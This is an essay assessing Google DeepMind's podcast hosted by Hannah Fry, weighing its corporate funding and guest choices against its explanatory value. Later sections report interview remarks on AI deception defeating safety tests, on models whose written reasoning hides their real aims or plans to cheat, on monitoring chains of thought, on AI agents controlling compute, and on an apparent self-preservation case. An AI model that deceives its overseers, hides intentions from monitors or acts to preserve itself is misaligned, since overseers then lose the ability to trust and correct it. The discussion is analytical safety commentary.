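# Criticism and defence of Hannah Fry's Google DeepMind podcast

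## Who makes the podcast and what it sets out to do

*Google DeepMind: The Podcast* is a series about artificial intelligence (AI) in which the mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry interviews researchers, most of whom work for Google DeepMind. The company commissions and publishes the series, which began in August 2019 and was still running in November 2026. Because the company is also the podcast's subject, listeners have reason to ask how much freedom Fry and the producers have, and how rigorously she tests her guests' claims.

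Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. Google formed it in 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London firm it already owned, with its Google Brain team. The laboratory builds the Gemini models, and its stated aim is to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

Fry earned a doctorate in fluid dynamics at University College London (UCL) in 2011, joined the staff the next year and later became Professor in the Mathematics of Cities there. In January 2025 she moved to the University of Cambridge as its first Professor of the Public Understanding of Mathematics. She has also presented BBC programmes for about a decade, including *Curious Cases* on Radio 4 and *The Secret Genius of Modern Life* on BBC Two. Her book *Hello World* (2018) is about the limits of algorithms, for instance when courts or hospitals rely on them. DeepMind began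 planning the podcast with her around the time the book came out, and the show notes of two early episodes recommend it. In 2026 she won the Leelavati Prize, the International Mathematical Union's award for bringing mathematics to the public (University of Cambridge, *Professor Hannah Fry wins Leelavati Prize*). Many listeners will therefore know and trust Fry before they hear an episode.

### From themed programmes to long interviews

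DeepMind released a trailer on 12 August 2019, four programmes on 20 August and one more each week until 17 September, making eight programmes in all. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Google DeepMind*, a catalogue of the show notes, lists the dates and guests. Most programmes in this first season took a theme, such as games, robotics or ethics, and Fry discussed it with several people in about half an hour. A few guests came from outside the company. Pearse Keane, an eye consultant at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, appeared in a programme on practical uses of AI, and the chess players Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, who had written a book about DeepMind's program AlphaZero, appeared in another.

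The second season followed the same plan. Its nine episodes ran from 25 January to 15 March 2022 and drew on more than 30 interviews, according to the company's announcement, *DeepMind* (Fildes, Yousif and colleagues, 2022). In its press release, which the trade newsletter Podnews carried as *DeepMind launches season two of its chart-topping AI podcast*, DeepMind said recording took six months and promised "exclusive access" to the people building the technology. Some speakers again came from outside the company, including staff of the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, the UK Met Office and Princeton University.

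After a gap of more than two years, the podcast returned on 14 August 2024 under the merged company's name. Fry now usually interviews one guest, sometimes two, for 40 to 55 minutes. The company films the conversations for YouTube, and the credits now include camera operators and video editors. With fewer people in each episode, outsiders have become rare, and nearly all the identified guests since 2024 work for Google DeepMind, another part of Google, or Isomorphic Labs or Waymo, which belong to Google's parent company, Alphabet. The clearest exception came in November 2024, when the Nobel laureates Paul Nurse and Jennifer Doudna took audience questions in an episode from a public event, the AI for Science Forum.

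The podcast released 13 episodes in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Moon.fm, a podcast directory, lists nine for 2026 up to 24 November, which brings the podcast's total to 53. Podcast apps that also count the two trailers show 55. In the latest two episodes, Fry spoke to Koray Kavukcuoglu, now Google's chief AI architect, whom she had first interviewed for the 2019 season (released 19 November), and to two neuroscience researchers, Maria Eckstein and Kim Stachenfeld (released 24 November).

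### The stated aims

*Welcome to the DeepMind podcast*, the launch post by Fildes and Christie (2019), gives the fullest account of why the podcast exists. People at science festivals and talks kept asking the company what AI was, what it was good for and whether it was safe, and staff could not meet everyone who wanted to know. A podcast seemed suitable because the format allows "nuanced discussion" and lets listeners hear from the people who do the work. Fildes and Christie thought existing podcasts on AI mostly served a technical audience, and they wanted theirs to reach curious people with no technical background.

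They also thought there was already plenty of conversation about the outcomes of AI research, both the potential and the risks, but "surprisingly little about how AI research is done", so they started from what researchers do all day. This is a sensible gap to fill, but a programme about how researchers work needs researchers as guests, and it has no obvious place for somebody who thinks the work is going too fast or that the company should not be doing it. Both early seasons gave a whole programme to ethical questions, such as bias and misuse, but the interviewees were DeepMind staff who worked on those questions.

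From the start, DeepMind wanted the podcast to excite listeners as well as inform them. Fildes and Christie hoped the topics would "convey the excitement of AI research" and bring out some of the challenges facing the field. An older DeepMind page for the show quotes Demis Hassabis, the company's co-founder and chief executive, who hoped that listeners would come to understand AI better and also sense "just how exhilarating an endeavour it is". On the same page, Fry introduced the second season and said she had seen "some pretty extraordinary things" in the laboratory.

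A programme on protein folding can easily give listeners both understanding and exhilaration, because DeepMind had a real triumph to describe. It is harder to do both when the question is whether a company's safety plans are good enough, because the informative answer may be discouraging.

The current description of the show, in Apple Podcasts' *Google DeepMind* listing, also promises "No hype. No spin, just compelling discussions and grand scientific ambition." The sentence before it is somewhat promotional, calling the company a "world-leading research lab" and referring to the "extraordinary ways" in which AI is changing the world. The slogan seems to have been added later, because Apple Podcasts' *DeepMind* listing from the time of the second season has similar praise for the laboratory but doesn't mention hype or spin. Neither listing names the writer of the text, so there is no basis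 for attributing the promise to Fry.

### Who does what

The podcast is an example of company-produced science communication, in which a company commissions and publishes explanations of its own research for the public. The podcast trade uses the broader term "branded podcast" for any series that a company commissions under its own name. DeepMind's second season won in that category at the Lovie Awards, a European internet prize (*Best Branded Podcast or Segment*, 2022). The company also entered the show for the American Webby Awards, where it was nominated once under science and education and once under technology.

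These award entries give people's employers, which the podcast's own credits mostly leave out. The Webby Awards' *DeepMind* entry lists Fry as "Freelance". The producer and the editor worked for Whistledown Productions, an outside company. Jon Fildes, the commissioner and executive producer, and Emma Yousif, the content producer, worked for DeepMind. The entry also credits DeepMind's head of creative and marketing, Jon Steinback, who was one of the four people who signed the company's announcement of the season.

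The table lists the main roles over time. Its last column uses the credits on the podcast's current web page, Google DeepMind's *The Podcast*, which match those of the 2025 episodes.

| Role | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 and current page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presenter | Hannah Fry | Hannah Fry | Hannah Fry | Hannah Fry |
| Commissioner | DeepMind (no person named) | Jon Fildes, DeepMind | Emma Yousif | Emma Yousif |
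| Lead producer | Louisa Field | Dan Hardoon, Whistledown | Dan Hardoon | Dan Hardoon |
| Editor | David Prest | David Prest, Whistledown | Rami Tzabar, TellTale Studios | Rami Tzabar |

Job titles in audio production usually have the following meanings, though they are used loosely and contracts can change them. A commissioner decides whether a series is made, sets the brief and budget, and normally hears a programme before release, with the right to ask for changes. A commissioner at a broadcaster such as the BBC does the same job, but the broadcaster is seldom the subject of the programme. A producer finds and briefs the guests, does the research, often drafts questions with the presenter and runs the recording. The editor of a speech programme is the senior colleague who judges whether the structure works and what should be cut. The audio and video editors, who are credited separately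 here, make the cuts. The presenter asks the questions. Some presenters also choose guests and rewrite scripts, while others arrive on the day and work from a producer's notes.

Yousif's present title is "Commissioner & Producer", which combines two of these jobs. If those words have their usual meaning, the person who represents the client also helps make the programmes. DeepMind employed Yousif in 2022. The later credits don't list an employer, though the title makes little sense for someone who doesn't represent the company.

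Outside firms have also played a large part in making the podcast. Whistledown's *DeepMind* page, about the first series, names Google as the client. The credits for the 2024 episodes place the editor, Rami Tzabar, at TellTale Studios. From April 2025 they give his name without a studio, and it is unclear whether the arrangement changed or only the wording. In *Want to make a podcast?*, the production company Antica advertises that it and its British partner Telltale make podcasts for "top brands and organizations", and lists Google DeepMind as its first example. An outside producer can bring professional habits that a company's own communications staff may lack, such as noticing when an answer is dull or evasive, but also depends on the client for the next contract. Hardoon has worked on the podcast since 2019, first as one of several producers and later as series producer, so production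 has had more continuity than the change of firms suggests.

Google DeepMind also holds the copyright, according to the Apple Podcasts listing, which names Fry as the "creator". A copyright owner can normally republish, shorten or take down a recording, unless it has agreed otherwise with the people who made it.

The podcast has the company's name in its title, and from 2019 most of its show notes disclosed who paid for it by ending the credits with "Commissioned by DeepMind" or, later, "Commissioned by Google DeepMind". That line last appeared in the notes for the episode of 28 November 2025. The notes for the 11 December episode had a shorter list of credits without it, and Moon.fm shows no credits for the ten episodes since. The line is still on the company's own page for the podcast.

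### What is known of the editorial terms

Disclosure does not show whether the podcast has editorial independence, meaning the power to choose guests, questions and cuts without the approval of whoever pays. Fry, the producers and Google DeepMind are not known to have said publicly whether the company approves the edits, whether guests or press officers see questions beforehand, or what Fry earns from the series.

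The closest thing to a statement is the 2019 launch post, which mainly covers topics and guests. Fildes and Christie wrote that the company and Fry had "worked together over the last 12 months to choose topics", so Fry had a say in what the first season covered. They wrote about guests in the company's voice, asking "Who should we interview?" and answering that the series "mostly features our own staff", a "practical decision" that made it easier to record interviews and test ideas. They invited listeners to write in if they thought the podcast should look beyond DeepMind's work. They also thanked Fry, the contributors and the producers for having "helped craft our initial idea into the final programmes", which credits the company with the original idea.

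The first season did not meet the definition of editorial independence in its choice of guests, because the company made at least the main decision, which was to draw on its own employees. The reason it gave is believable for a firm making its first podcast in 2019. It is less convincing for a series with a studio, a film crew and seven years' experience, yet an even larger share of the guests since 2024 have come from the company and related companies. Nobody has said whether Fry has asked for outside guests.

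The published record doesn't show who controls the podcast's questions and cuts. Fry was freelance in 2022, not on DeepMind's staff, but that leaves open what she had agreed to. A commissioner may have the right to approve every edit and hardly ever use it, and a presenter may have complete freedom in the studio but no say over what the producers cut. The credits would look the same whether Fry has as much freedom as any broadcaster or the company checks each episode line by line.

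## The charge that the podcast is promotional and its questions soft

The case against the podcast is that Google DeepMind chooses the presenter, guests and subjects, and gains when the public thinks well of its work. On this view, awkward subjects will therefore be missing or will come up only as softball questions, which a guest can answer comfortably because the interviewer presents no contrary evidence and doesn't follow up.

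The launch post by Fildes and Christie is good evidence for part of the first step, since it shows that the company chose to feature mostly its own staff in 2019. For the newer episodes, the guest lists are the main evidence of how the company chooses guests.

The second step is also partly documented, since Fildes and Christie hoped the series would convey excitement about AI research. The size of the benefit is a guess. Google DeepMind's August 2024 interview, *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis*, has had at least 199,000 views on YouTube, but nobody is known to have measured whether listeners trust the company more afterwards.

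The third step is an inference that could be wrong even if the first two are right. A company might decide that a credible programme serves it better than a flattering one, and leave the presenter alone. Friendly questions also have other causes, since many science programmes with no sponsor are gentle with scientists because their makers want an explanation and see no reason to argue.

### The argument from funding

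Very few people have publicly made this charge about Fry's podcast. No journalist or academic is known to have published a sustained criticism of it or of Fry's part in it. The closest criticism from a named person is a short 2024 forum post complaining about Hassabis. Critics have written much more about Google's money elsewhere, and the argument from funding is mostly taken from that writing.

*How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics*, a *New Statesman* investigation (Williams, 2019), used freedom of information requests to find out what Google paid British universities. Oxford had received at least £17 million in five years. Much of that went to technical research, but Google and DeepMind also supported work on AI ethics at the Oxford Internet Institute. Lina Dencik of Cardiff University told Williams that such funding "creates a level of dependency", especially when academics are under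 pressure to find outside money. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, had gone further in *Nature*, arguing that a university "abdicates its central role" if it lets a firm pay for research on that firm's core business practices.

Google defended its grants, telling Williams that researchers who receive them often publish work it disagrees with. The Oxford institute responded by pointing to recent papers that acknowledged DeepMind's funding, criticised the industry and called for stricter regulation. One critic, the Campaign for Accountability, an American group that had counted 329 papers with some Google funding, turned out to have itself taken money from Oracle, which was fighting Google in court.

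Dencik's point applies fairly well to the podcast. A presenter who hopes for another series depends on the commissioner just as an outside producer does, and may soften a question without anyone asking for it. This would be true of any presenter in that position, so it is not evidence about Fry's motives. The podcast is harder to defend than funded research in one respect, because Google DeepMind publishes the interviews itself, while an academic with a grant can still publish a paper the funder dislikes. But the podcast is more open about the company's involvement. It has the company's name in its title, whereas Williams found two papers that did not mention DeepMind's support for their authors.

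A closer parallel to Fry's situation comes from City AM. Its column *Should Robert Peston really be making adverts for Google?* objected to ITV's political editor reading adverts for Google's AI on *The Rest is Money*, the podcast he presents with Steph McGovern. The columnist, a self-described great admirer of DeepMind, argued that political editors must be "free from accusations of bias" because the public relies on them to explain what AI will do to the country. The column does not mention Fry, who is not a political editor. Its concern about appearances still applies to her to some extent, since many listeners know her from the BBC and may expect the same independence here.

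### Guests and subjects over the past year

If the argument from funding is right, outsiders and awkward subjects should be rare. The table lists the eleven episodes from 11 December 2025 to 24 November 2026, based on the show notes on Moon.fm.

| Date | Subject | Named guests | Further material in the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | The arrival of AGI | Shane Legg | A paper on levels of AGI |
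| 16 December 2025 | The future of intelligence | Demis Hassabis | Past episodes |
| 10 March 2026 | Ten years of AlphaGo | Thore Graepel, Pushmeet Kohli | Two films, *AlphaGo* and *The Thinking Game* |
| 23 June 2026 | Large numbers of AI agents | None | Three research papers |
| 10 July 2026 | What happens inside AI models | Neel Nanda | The company's website |
| 26 August 2026 | Uncertainty | Zoubin Ghahramani | None |
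| 9 September 2026 | Weather forecasting | Peter Battaglia | WeatherNext 3, a forecasting model |
| 1 October 2026 | Watermarks for AI output | None | SynthID Bio, which marks protein designs |
| 11 November 2026 | The human genome | None | AlphaGenome 2, a model that reads DNA |
| 19 November 2026 | Gemini and AGI | Koray Kavukcuoglu | None |
| 24 November 2026 | AI and the brain | Maria Eckstein, Kim Stachenfeld | None |

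Eight of the ten named guests work for Google DeepMind. The notes describe the other two, Eckstein and Stachenfeld, as neuroscience researchers and don't give an employer. None of the eleven entries mentions an outside critic, but three don't name a guest, so the count is slightly incomplete.

Three consecutive episodes, released between September and November, each accompany a product or announcement. A looser count would reach six by adding the episode about Gemini, the AlphaGo anniversary episode with its two films about the company's work, and the Hassabis interview, which Fry recorded just after the release of Gemini 3.

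The other five are harder to call advertising. According to the notes for Ghahramani's episode, AI usually answers "with unwavering authority" even when it is wrong, which is a fault of Gemini as much as of its rivals. Part of the June episode covers security and traps for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. So the company lets Fry discuss weaknesses in the technology, but the podcast covers disputes about the company's own conduct much less often. None of the eleven episodes is mainly about Google's contracts with armed forces, for example, or its use of other people's writing and pictures to train models.

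A defender can fairly reply that a research laboratory's podcast will naturally feature its own researchers, and Battaglia is an obvious person to explain how WeatherNext 3 works. The reply is weaker when the subject is public policy. In December 2024 Fry devoted an episode to the regulation of AI with Nicklas Lundblad, who worked on policy for Google DeepMind. Lundblad no doubt knew the subject well, but he also represented a company that new rules would restrict. A second guest from a regulator or a campaign group would have fitted the format, and the notes for the latest episodes ask listeners to recommend guests.

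### The August 2024 interview with Hassabis

Guest lists can't show how Fry treats the people she interviews. Her two recent conversations with Hassabis are a good place to look, because he runs the company and can answer for its decisions.

The official description of the first one promised a discussion of "the need for rigorous AI safety measures". About ten of its 50 minutes went to open-source models, containment and regulation. The fullest published notes on it are in Zach Stein-Perlman's *Demis Hassabis* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose members often write about risks from AI.

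Fry asked whether an AGI could be contained. Hassabis said that nobody yet knew how. In his view, ordinary security and sandboxing (running a system in a sealed-off environment) would be enough for the systems that come before AGI, but not for one smarter than people. Researchers would have to design new methods, he said, and "when that time comes we'll have better ideas for how to contain that". These might include using AI tools to monitor the next generation of systems.

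This is a striking thing for the head of an AGI laboratory to say, particularly one who also told Fry that AGI might arrive within a decade. It calls for a follow-up question, such as what the company would do if the better ideas didn't come. Stein-Perlman recorded none, and according to the timings in the post, the conversation moved on to regulation within about 80 seconds. The notes are selective, so they may omit a brief follow-up.

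Hassabis wanted governments to be "nimble and light-footed" on regulation. He said they should first update existing rules in fields such as health and transport, and test the most advanced models. New rules might make sense "maybe in a couple years time", when the risks were clearer. He also said that the field lacked good tests for dangerous capabilities, and that he would test first for deception, because a deceptive system could cheat on all the other tests. That answer gives a general audience a short, useful explanation of why testing an AI is harder than testing a car.

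Later in the conversation, Hassabis distinguished misuse by people from an AI "going off the rails" by itself, and said the two problems needed different solutions. Stein-Perlman commented, "No elaboration".

Stein-Perlman thought Hassabis seemed reasonable, but was "somewhat disappointed that he said little about risks and safety plans". Stein-Perlman also criticised the wait-and-see approach to regulation, arguing that governments could already set up a licensing system for large training runs or make laboratories disclose more about dangerous capabilities. Even so, Stein-Perlman considered Hassabis "no worse than anyone else in the industry".

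Stein-Perlman directed these criticisms at the guest and did not blame Fry for any of them, so the post should not be counted as a review of her interviewing. But an interviewer has some influence over how much a guest says, and follow-up questions are meant for answers with "no elaboration".

The post drew only two replies. A user called huw found it "refreshing" to hear from a leader who at least nominally cares about safety, doesn't present current systems as AGI and speaks openly to the public. Johan de Kock thanked Stein-Perlman for selecting the highlights. One disappointed listener and one pleased one are thin evidence either way.

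The conversation was friendly, but it also made news. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis says AI is both overhyped and underhyped* reported that Hassabis thought many start-ups were promising things the technology couldn't do, and that he wanted countries to cooperate on regulation. The article introduced his remarks as coming from "a recent podcast", a phrase that doesn't tell readers that Hassabis's own company made the podcast.

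### The December 2025 interview with Hassabis

Fry interviewed Hassabis again for the episode that Google DeepMind released on 16 December 2025. Near the start she recalled his early promise that AI would crack "root node" problems, scientific problems whose solution opens the way to many others. "You've made pretty good on your promise, I have to say," she said, and asked for an update. Hassabis talked about new materials, nuclear fusion and quantum computing.

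Fry soon asked a better question. She had found a recent remark in which Hassabis said that, given the choice, "we would have left AI in the lab for longer" and perhaps cured cancer. She asked him, "Do you think that we lost something by not taking that slower route?"

Hassabis said that something had been lost and something gained. The original plan was to approach AGI in small steps, examine the safety of each one, and release scientific tools along the way. AlphaFold, the company's program for predicting protein shapes, was the model for this. The success of chatbots had instead created a "pretty crazy race condition", with companies and even countries rushing to overtake each other, which made rigorous science hard. He thought Google DeepMind was getting the balance right. A further sentence, "But it makes it harder", appears in the machine transcript in StationLM's *The Future of Intelligence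 with Demis Hassabis (Co-founder and CEO of DeepMind)* (2025).

The exchange counts in Fry's favour. She had done her research and used Hassabis's own words, and her polite question drew an admission that a hostile one might not have. But the regret about speed that she quoted was already public. The natural next question was how the race had affected the step-by-step safety work in the original plan, and whether Google DeepMind had cut any of it short.

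Fry raised the subject of scaling, which means improving models by making them larger and training them on more data. She said people had predicted a year earlier that it would hit a wall, yet Gemini 3 was "leading on this whole range of different benchmarks", and she asked how that had been possible. This was a softball question, because it presented the sceptics only as people whom Gemini had proved wrong and let Hassabis say that other companies had slowed down while Google had the "broadest and deepest research bench". Hassabis did volunteer that there were "maybe" diminishing returns.

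Her questions then became more demanding. She called Gemini 3 "an exceptional model" but said that it still hallucinated, or made things up, and that by one measure it gave answers when it should have declined. She asked whether it could give a confidence score, as AlphaFold does. Hassabis agreed that this was missing and that the model "still sometimes forces itself to answer when it probably shouldn't". Fry then asked whether the system didn't already calculate a probability for each next word or word fragment. Hassabis said that it does, but that those probabilities don't measure the model's confidence in a whole statement.

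Here Fry praised the product but also challenged it seriously, testing a claim with evidence and a follow-up question. She also challenged the company on its simulated worlds, asking how it could avoid physics that "looks plausible" but is wrong. Hassabis conceded that the simulations were not yet accurate enough to rely on for robotics. Fry, a mathematician, asks her most searching questions about technical faults.

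In the second half she returned to risk several times. She asked what would happen if there were an AI bubble and it burst. Hassabis thought parts of the industry probably were in a bubble, especially start-ups with enormous valuations and little to show for them, but said Google would be in a strong position either way, then listed products that Gemini could improve. She also said that people who talk to chatbots for hours might end up "self-radicalising", and asked how to prevent it. Hassabis said that "some systems" had agreed with their users too readily, and that Gemini 3 had a personality that would push back.

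That last answer is a safety claim, a laboratory's statement that its systems, tests or plans keep a risk acceptably low. Fry could have asked how often Gemini 3 pushes back and who had checked. Instead, she asked which current development in AI came closest to Hassabis's vision of AGI.

The same thing happened when she asked whether it would take "an incident" to make the world pay attention. Hassabis hoped not. "Most of the main labs are pretty responsible," he said, and commercial pressure would help, because businesses would avoid AI agents from "cowboy" suppliers. This seems to conflict with the earlier answer that commercial competition had produced a crazy race. The two may be compatible, since customers can demand reliable products while companies still rush to release them, but Fry did not ask him to reconcile them. She next asked whether humans would always be able to do some things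 that machines couldn't.

Near the end, Fry returned to the race with a personal question, asking whether the leaders of AI companies felt solidarity or whether competition kept them apart. Hassabis said it was probably the "most ferocious capitalist" competition there had ever been. He admitted that he loved it in many ways, but recognised that more was at stake than the success of companies. It would be unfair to say Fry dropped the subject after the first answer, but she never asked what Google DeepMind might do to slow the race, or what it would give up to do so.

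Everyone Fry quoted in the interview worked for Google DeepMind: Hassabis, Legg and the team behind Genie, which generates simulated worlds. She mentioned other people's doubts about scaling and an AI bubble, but named no outside critic. The choice of guests doesn't fully explain this omission, because an interviewer can present a critic's argument without inviting the critic.

Fry also reminded Hassabis that he had told her in August 2024 that AI was overhyped in the short term and underhyped in the long term. He had also said that day that nobody knew how to contain an AGI and that new regulation might make sense in a couple of years. Fry did not bring up either of those statements, though both were due for an update after sixteen months.

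Near the end, Fry asked Hassabis what worried him most about the next decade. He named AI agents, saying that the risks would rise as they became more autonomous and that he was "quite worried" about what they might be able to do in two or three years. He said the company was working on cyber defence to prepare for millions of agents on the internet. Fry then asked what he was most looking forward to and whether he would retire one day.

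## The defence that it explains research well and is open about its funding

A defender can accept that Google DeepMind pays for the podcast and supplies most of the guests, and still think it benefits the public. Listeners hear researchers directly for most of an hour, while a news report might use two sentences from the same conversation. Fry is a mathematician who asks how things work. The company's name is in the title, so the connection isn't hidden. Because the makers set out to explain research, critics should judge the podcast as they would a public lecture, not as an investigation.

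This is a good defence of an episode about weather forecasting. It needs more scrutiny when the subject is AGI or safety, because guests who explain those subjects often also make predictions or safety claims, which listeners can't easily check.

### What reviewers liked

The fullest favourable review from the time of the first season is Vanessa Rivera-Quiñones's *Diving into the DeepMind podcast* (2019), which recommended the series to readers of an American Mathematical Society blog. She has a doctorate in mathematics and most enjoyed the analogies between AI and human experience. In one of her favourite episodes, Matt Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, described evidence that human brains learn by replaying memories. A program learning an Atari game similarly goes back over games it has already played. The comparison gives a beginner a correct idea of the method,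 unlike many analogies about AI.

She also praised the notes and further resources that came with each half-hour episode, and called the series "a great way to make AI research more accessible". She quoted DeepMind's reasons for making the podcast, so her readers could see where it came from, but she did not discuss its independence or set out to check its facts. Her summary includes the statement that data centres consume 3% of the world's energy, which is too high. At the time they used roughly 1% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only part of the energy people use.

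Later praise has come mostly from award juries. The 2022 Lovie Award was for branded podcasts, so the judges compared the series with other companies' productions, not with journalism. There is no known review of similar length about the episodes since 2024, so the case for them has to be made from the episodes themselves.

### Shane Legg's definition of AGI

Fry's interview with Shane Legg, released in December 2025, is a good test of the defence. Legg co-founded DeepMind, is its chief AGI scientist and helped to popularise the term AGI. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he told Fry that people often disagree about when AGI will arrive because they define it differently.

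Legg distinguished several levels. "Minimal AGI" can do the kinds of mental tasks that people can typically do. "Full AGI", which is closer to the company's stated aim, can do everything human minds have managed, including inventing new theories in physics. Artificial superintelligence would go far beyond that, though he admitted that every definition he had tried had significant problems.

Fry then put some rival definitions to him. Some people would set an AI a hard exam of 2,500 questions, or ask it to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, or have it turn $100,000 into a million. Legg thought the money test too narrow, since a trading program might pass it and be able to do nothing else. He proposed a test in two stages:

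1. Testers give the AI thousands of tasks for which they know typical human performance. If it falls short on any of them, it isn't minimal AGI.
2. If it passes, a team spends a month or two looking for an ordinary mental task that it can't do. The team may examine the inside of the system. If they still find nothing, Legg would say that minimal AGI has, for practical purposes, arrived.

Suppose the testers try this on a model of the kind Legg was describing in 2025. It speaks 150 languages, which no person does. Then they show it a diagram of dots joined by lines and ask how many lines meet at a particular dot, which a person can work out by counting. Legg said AI was still poor at this, so the model fails, and its 150 languages don't help because the test doesn't average scores across tasks. A listener who follows this can see why one expert says AI already outperforms people while another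 says AGI hasn't arrived, even though they agree on what the model can do.

That is a very good explanation for the public. Fry improved it by listing alternatives, because Legg then had to say what was wrong with each. She did not ask who would choose the tasks and the testers, which would matter if the company that built the system also announced the result.

Fry should have challenged a later explanation more. When she asked whether AI would go beyond human science, Legg answered by comparing a brain with a data centre.

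| | Human brain | Data centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
| Weight | A few pounds | Several million pounds | About a million |
| Signal frequency | 100 to 200 hertz | 10 billion hertz | 50 to 100 million |
| Signal speed | 30 metres per second | 300,000 kilometres per second | 10 million |

The ratios in the last column follow from Legg's figures and fit his summary of six to eight orders of magnitude, or factors of a million to a hundred million. They are a good reason to doubt that the brain is the upper limit of intelligence, but they don't show that anyone knows how to turn the extra power and speed into better thinking. Large data centres had most of these advantages for years before they could run a program that held a decent conversation. The frequency comparison also overstates the machine's advantage, because the brain has billions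 of cells working at once. Legg did say that progress would depend on a better understanding of how to build intelligent systems. Fry was well qualified to ask how much of the argument rested on that condition, but she moved on to what superintelligence would mean for society.

Fry was more persistent about jobs. When Legg suggested that 20 software engineers might soon do the work of 100, she brought up the other 80 and graduates looking for their first jobs. She asked which industries would escape. Legg mentioned plumbers, whom robots won't replace soon, and influencers, whose followers value a real person. "That leaves a lot of people though, doesn't it?" she said. Legg replied that specialists in every field needed to take AGI seriously. He had already conceded that far too few people were working out how an economy would function after AGI. Without being hostile, Fry had shown listeners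 that he had no plan for those workers.

Fry was much less sceptical about Legg's timetable. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, as he had for over a decade, and expected full AGI within ten years. Fry compared the situation to March 2020, when experts on the pandemic were warning people who were still going to pubs and football matches. The comparison assumes that Legg is right, but Legg was more cautious and pointed out that most predictions of enormous change do not come true.

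In her closing remarks Fry told listeners that "we are standing right on the bend of the curve" and that Legg had "a habit of being right". An exponential curve grows by the same proportion in each equal period, so the place where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph. Legg's best-known prediction had not yet come true or failed. The podcast's description promises no hype, but Fry was more excited here than her guest, and she mentioned no expert who expected AGI later than he did.

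The most important missing objection is that companies shouldn't build superintelligence at all, at least for now. In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many other researchers and public figures signed a statement calling for a ban on developing it until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Legg touched on this when he said global competition might make its development impossible to stop. Google DeepMind is one of the competitors, so Fry could have asked what it would take for the company to stop.

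### Reading an AI's reasoning

Legg's main safety proposal comes up again in two of the 2026 episodes, so regular listeners have had several chances to learn about it. Many AI models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In chain-of-thought monitoring, people or other programs read those steps for signs that the model is about to do something harmful.

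Legg calls his version "system two safety", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick instinct (system one) and slow deliberation (system two). A simple rule against lying gives the wrong answer when a lie would save someone from attackers. A model that reasons about the consequences can handle the exception, and Legg thought such a model could in principle become more ethical than people, because it would apply its principles more consistently.

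Fry asked how engineers would build this in. She pointed out that saving as many lives as possible may be a sensible principle for driverless cars, but in medicine it could justify killing one healthy patient to save five others. She asked how anyone could make sure that the AI reasoned in the right direction. Legg said that nobody could guarantee it, just as no honest surgeon promises that an operation is completely safe. The company tests models before release, including whether they will help with bioweapons or hacking, and could withhold a model if the results are bad. It also monitors models after release.

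Legg also raised the best-known objection to his own proposal, that the written reasoning may not reflect what the system is really trying to do. A model can reach an answer for one reason and write down another. He said researchers had to check for this, but Fry did not ask how they check or how often the reasoning is misleading. She also did not ask whether a test result had ever stopped a release, which would have helped listeners assess the safety claim.

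The episode of 19 November 2026 adds a useful detail about training. In it, Fry interviewed the head of the organisation that commissions her podcast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had led Google DeepMind since August, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*. They discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build the next ones. Kavukcuoglu said AI agents now controlled part of the company's computing power and used it to run experiments for the next Gemini model.

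He also said that the company does not reward the agents' chains of thought during training. If, for example, trainers penalise an agent for writing down a plan to cheat on a task, the agent may learn not to cheat, or it may learn to cheat without writing about it, and the trainers can't easily tell which has happened. If they leave the reasoning alone, the agent has less reason to disguise it, and people can review its intentions before it acts. This precaution is sensible, but it removes only one cause of misleading reasoning, and it helps only if someone reads what the agents write.

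Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, pointed out that it was still unclear after the episode how much computing power the agents control, which experiments they may run, what approval they need and how often people review their work. These are basic questions about a safety measure. Kavukcuoglu did acknowledge some limits, saying full recursive self-improvement was still far off. SmartHome Kompass, a German technology site, reported from another outlet's summary that he also said AI models could produce convincing pictures of currents and collisions without an exact grasp of the physics.

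Ten days later, the *Financial Times* published an interview in which he credited recursive self-improvement with Gemini's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) described it as "a major factor" in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The two statements are compatible, since agents can speed up research long before they can do all of it. But someone who heard only that the full version was far away might underestimate how much the partial version already mattered. Radar Digital noted that Google gave no figure for self-improvement's contribution.

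Kavukcuoglu also told Fry that no benchmark would ever show that AGI had arrived. He would look instead at whether people trusted AI products enough to let them make decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the two-stage test Legg described on the same podcast eleven months earlier. Trust is also a worse measure, because people can trust a product that doesn't deserve it. The podcast deserves some credit for broadcasting both views. The press reports cover Kavukcuoglu's answers but hardly mention Fry's questions, so it is unclear from them whether she put Legg's test to him.

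Between those two episodes, in July 2026, Fry interviewed Neel Nanda, who leads research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The timecodes on Moon.fm show ten minutes on chain-of-thought monitoring, 17 on interpretability techniques and 14 on auditing models for safety. Most news programmes could not give a technical subject nearly that much time. According to the notes, the episode discusses the "inherent limits" of the work, but they also call interpretability "absolutely essential" for safe AI.

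Nanda is a good choice of guest because he is open about his doubts about parts of his own field, and anyone who hears that the field is essential should hear those doubts too. In a September 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes long interviews about AI risk, he described a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself, until his team investigated and found that it was just confused. By then he had also concluded that the most ambitious hope for interpretability, a deep and reliable understanding of what an AI is thinking, was probably dead.

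The notes for the Nanda episode also mistakenly list "spare autoencoders" among the elegant structures that researchers are discovering inside AI models. The correct term is sparse autoencoders, and they are tools that researchers build to separate a model's tangled internal activity into simpler parts. A beginner who relied on the notes would mistake a research tool for something found inside the model. The notes are unsigned, so the error is little evidence against Fry or Nanda, but explanation is supposed to be the podcast's greatest strength.

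### Whether the company's name is enough

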